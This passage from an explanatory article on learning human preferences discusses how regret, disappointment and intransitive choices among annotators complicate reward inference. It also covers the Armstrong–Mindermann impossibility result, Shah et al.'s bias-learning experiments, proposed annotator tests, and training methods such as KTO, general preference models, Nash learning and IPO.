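| They favour the worse average | −3 | +69.7 |

Correcting for regret that annotators don't feel would also be a mistake. The program would estimate the rare loss at 20 when it is 69.7, and the robot would take a gamble that loses 4.27 on average.

Another question, which replaces the frequent outcome with one twice as good, can help separate the first two explanations. Annotators who favour the better average pick the gamble 17% of the time, while those who follow regret theory do so 99% of the time. But no question can separate annotators who favour the better average from those who favour the worse one, because reversing both the values and the way of choosing always gives the same answers.

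Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Without assumptions about the planner, even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour cannot rule out any reward, because the planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

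Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd: that the person wants nothing and acts on reflex, that they want to do whatever they are doing at every moment, or that they want the opposite of what they do and always choose the worst action. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can influence how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, but argue only informally that the realistic ones are complex. They conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which it cannot learn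 from observation alone.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested some assumptions of this kind. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which lets a program combine evidence from many tasks. But this still allows the explanation in which both the values and the way of choosing are reversed, so they also assumed either that people act nearly optimally or that the program knows the true reward in some of the tasks.

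They simulated people with and without biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, some of whom also made random errors. A neural network then tried to infer each person's reward from their behaviour in small grid worlds. The table shows how much of the greatest possible reward a robot would obtain by acting on what the program had inferred, averaged over all the simulated people:

| What the program assumed | Share of the greatest possible reward |
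|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
| People are optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Nothing about biases, but some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| People are close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing about biases or how close to optimal people are | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming there were none, but only with one of the two extra assumptions. The neural network planned imprecisely, so for biased people who made no random errors, the program did better when it assumed perfect rationality and planned exactly. When people made random errors, that approach usually did much worse. None of the simulated people felt regret, so the experiment doesn't show how well a program could learn that bias.

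The delivery game and bets with known payoffs satisfy the assumption that some rewards are known, so developers could use them to measure annotators' regret function φ and then apply it where the reward is unknown. However, Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Regret may not even be stable within a single task, because in Bleichrodt and colleagues' 2010 measurements, the same person's two exponents were almost uncorrelated.

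A bias can be informative if the program models it. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person chooses whether to go near a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away regardless of the rewards' sizes, so their behaviour doesn't show which is larger. An optimistic person risks going for the larger one.

But even a perfect measurement of φ would not settle whether regret should count. Developers could treat φ as part of what annotators want or as a bias in how they choose, and both interpretations fit the same answers. Asking people which is right may not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the choices.

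### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Developers can still test whether luck, cycles or a curved φ affect their own annotators' answers. The comparisons in this part are proposals, and their percentages are predictions from the models.

To measure the effect of luck, developers could show annotators two clips in which a robot takes the same action in the same state but gets different results. Suppose that the action pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The advantage-based model predicts an even split, because the decision is the same in both clips. Let w be the weight that annotators put on luck, where 0 means that they judge only the decision and 1 means that they judge only the result. The results differ by 2, so

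P(lucky clip preferred) = logistic(2w)

If annotators prefer the lucky clip 73% of the time, w is 0.5, because logistic(1) = 0.73. With 100 independent answers, the margin of error for w would be about 0.2 either way.

This calculation assumes a particular rate of random errors, which developers can check with pairs that involve no luck. If one action is certain to give a reward of +1 and another is certain to give −1, annotators should prefer the better one 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 73% of the time, they are making more errors than the formula assumes. A 73% preference for the lucky clip would then mean that w is 1, so these annotators judge entirely by results.

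A bad result may also make a robot look less capable, which could affect preferences as the crash video did in the study by Dandekar and colleagues. To limit this effect, developers could tell annotators the odds and show everyone the same representative sample of the robot's behaviour beforehand.

The same test could help distinguish disappointment from a simple preference for good results. If the chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, a loss becomes more disappointing, although the payoffs stay the same. With D(g) = 0.2g² for positive gaps, Loomes and Sugden's disappointment theory predicts that the preference for the winning clip rises from 92% to 93%. Someone who judges only the result would not change their answer. But detecting this difference would require thousands of answers.

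Developers could test for cycles by asking the same annotator about all three pairs in a triple several times. At the error rate in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues, mistakes alone produce a cycle 13.5% of the time with one answer per pair. Taking the majority of five answers per pair as the person's preference lowers this to about 3%. This assumes that errors are independent, so the repetitions should be far enough apart that people don't remember their earlier answers.

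A cycle that persists when the questions are repeated might still depend on how they are presented. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend also checking whether answers stay the same when the wording or order changes. If a cycle disappears when the two clips swap places on the screen, it probably did not reflect a preference. The researchers add that consistency checks cannot detect every problem, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently answer the wrong question. Likewise, an annotator who always judges results when the developers want them to judge decisions would pass every consistency check.

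Rematching outcomes would test whether φ is curved. Loewenfeld and Zheng used this method with people who were choosing bets, and developers could adapt it for annotators who judge a robot's actions. Suppose that two actions have the following payoffs in three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action R | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Action S | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The actions have the same payoffs and probabilities, so an annotator with a linear φ has no preference between them. R is ahead by 4 in one state and behind by 2 in each of the other two. With φ(d) = d^k, the predicted share who prefer R depends on k:

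| k | Share who prefer R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 69% |

Annotators must judge the actions before they see a result. If they judged only clips of the results, they would prefer R about 41% of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence of a concave φ. Developers should also include the reverse arrangement, in which S pays 3, 1 and 5. R is then ahead by 2 in two states and behind by 4 in the third, so its predicted share for k = 1.5 falls to 31%. A difference in R's share between the two arrangements would show that the way payoffs are matched across states matters, even if some annotators like R for another reason.

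These three tests do not show whether annotators expect to feel regret. Developers could test this by varying what annotators expect to find out. Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people's choices between gambles depended on which results they expected to learn. The same approach could work when annotators choose actions for a system that will later act on their behalf. Some annotators would know in advance that they will see what the rejected action would have produced, while others would know that nobody will ever find out. If the payoffs and odds are identical but the two groups choose differently, the difference is evidence of anticipated regret. The choices of annotators who will never find out may be a better guide to what they value, although some may still regret what they imagine they missed.

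### Models that give up an assumption

Developers can also change the preference model without first finding out why people depart from the usual one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses prospect theory's idea that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each reply, so annotators don't have to compare them.

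KTO gives reply y to prompt x a score, r, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the model being trained is to produce the reply than the starting model:

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The reference point, z, is the average score of the replies that the model being trained would produce. Training then maximises the average of these values:

- for a good reply, λ_G × logistic(β(r − z))
- for a bad reply, λ_B × logistic(β(z − r))

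λ_G and λ_B set the importance of good and bad replies, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. A larger λ_B makes bad replies count for more, much as losses do in prospect theory. The flattening means that each further improvement in r adds less value: with β and λ_G both equal to 1, raising r from 1 to 2 above the reference point increases the value from 0.73 to 0.88, but raising it to 3 only increases it to 0.95.

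Although KTO builds on prospect theory, its reference point resembles the one in disappointment theory. KTO compares each reply with the average of what the model would produce, rather than with a particular rejected reply. But its value curve is chosen in advance and not fitted to annotators, so training with KTO doesn't measure how much disappointment they feel.

KTO's simple labels also lose information. They don't show which of two good replies is better, or that one bad reply is slightly unhelpful while another is dangerous. This resembles the problem in case 1, where annotators could only reject a losing clip, however large the loss.

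KTO can still work well in practice. It beat DPO in all five 2026 results given earlier from *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, though those experiments did not use human annotators.

Other models keep the comparisons but give up the assumption that preferences are transitive. A *general preference model* gives each option several numbers instead of one. With two numbers per option, a₁ and a₂ for option A and b₁ and b₂ for option B, the formula is

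P(A preferred to B) = logistic(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the expression in brackets, as in Fishburn's skew-symmetric theory. Two numbers per option are enough to reproduce the cycle in case 4 exactly:

| Option | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 1 | 0 |
| Long shot | 0 | 0.46 |
| Sure thing | −4.22 | −0.09 |

For the likely win against the long shot, the formula gives 1 × 0.46 − 0 × 0 = 0.46, so 61% of annotators prefer the likely win. The other two comparisons give 1.94 and 0.09, which also match the regret sums. Larger sets of options may need more numbers for each option. In 2025, Yifan Zhang and colleagues published a model of this kind and reported that it predicted preferences more accurately than a Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better.

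However, a general preference model doesn't rank the options, so developers need another rule for deciding what the system should do. One option is Nash learning from human feedback, whose objective for a policy π and its rivals π′ is to

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

In case 4, this gives the maximal lottery described earlier. *Identity preference optimization* (IPO) instead favours options with a high average probability of beating a fixed comparison policy's replies, while keeping the trained model close to its starting point. If we compare each option in case 4 equally often with the other two, the long shot wins 63% of the time, the likely win 55% and the sure thing 32%. IPO would therefore favour the long shot, even though most annotators prefer the likely win to the long shot.

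Both rules use the annotators' choice probabilities, so any regret in those choices also affects the trained policy. Developers who agree with Bleichrodt and Wakker could instead fit the utilities and φ separately, then use only the utilities when the system acts. In case 2, such a system would recover the values of 3 and −20 and take the gamble. But this works only if the fitted φ is correct. If annotators reject the gamble because the rare loss is worth −69.7 to them, the system would wrongly attribute their legitimate concern to regret.
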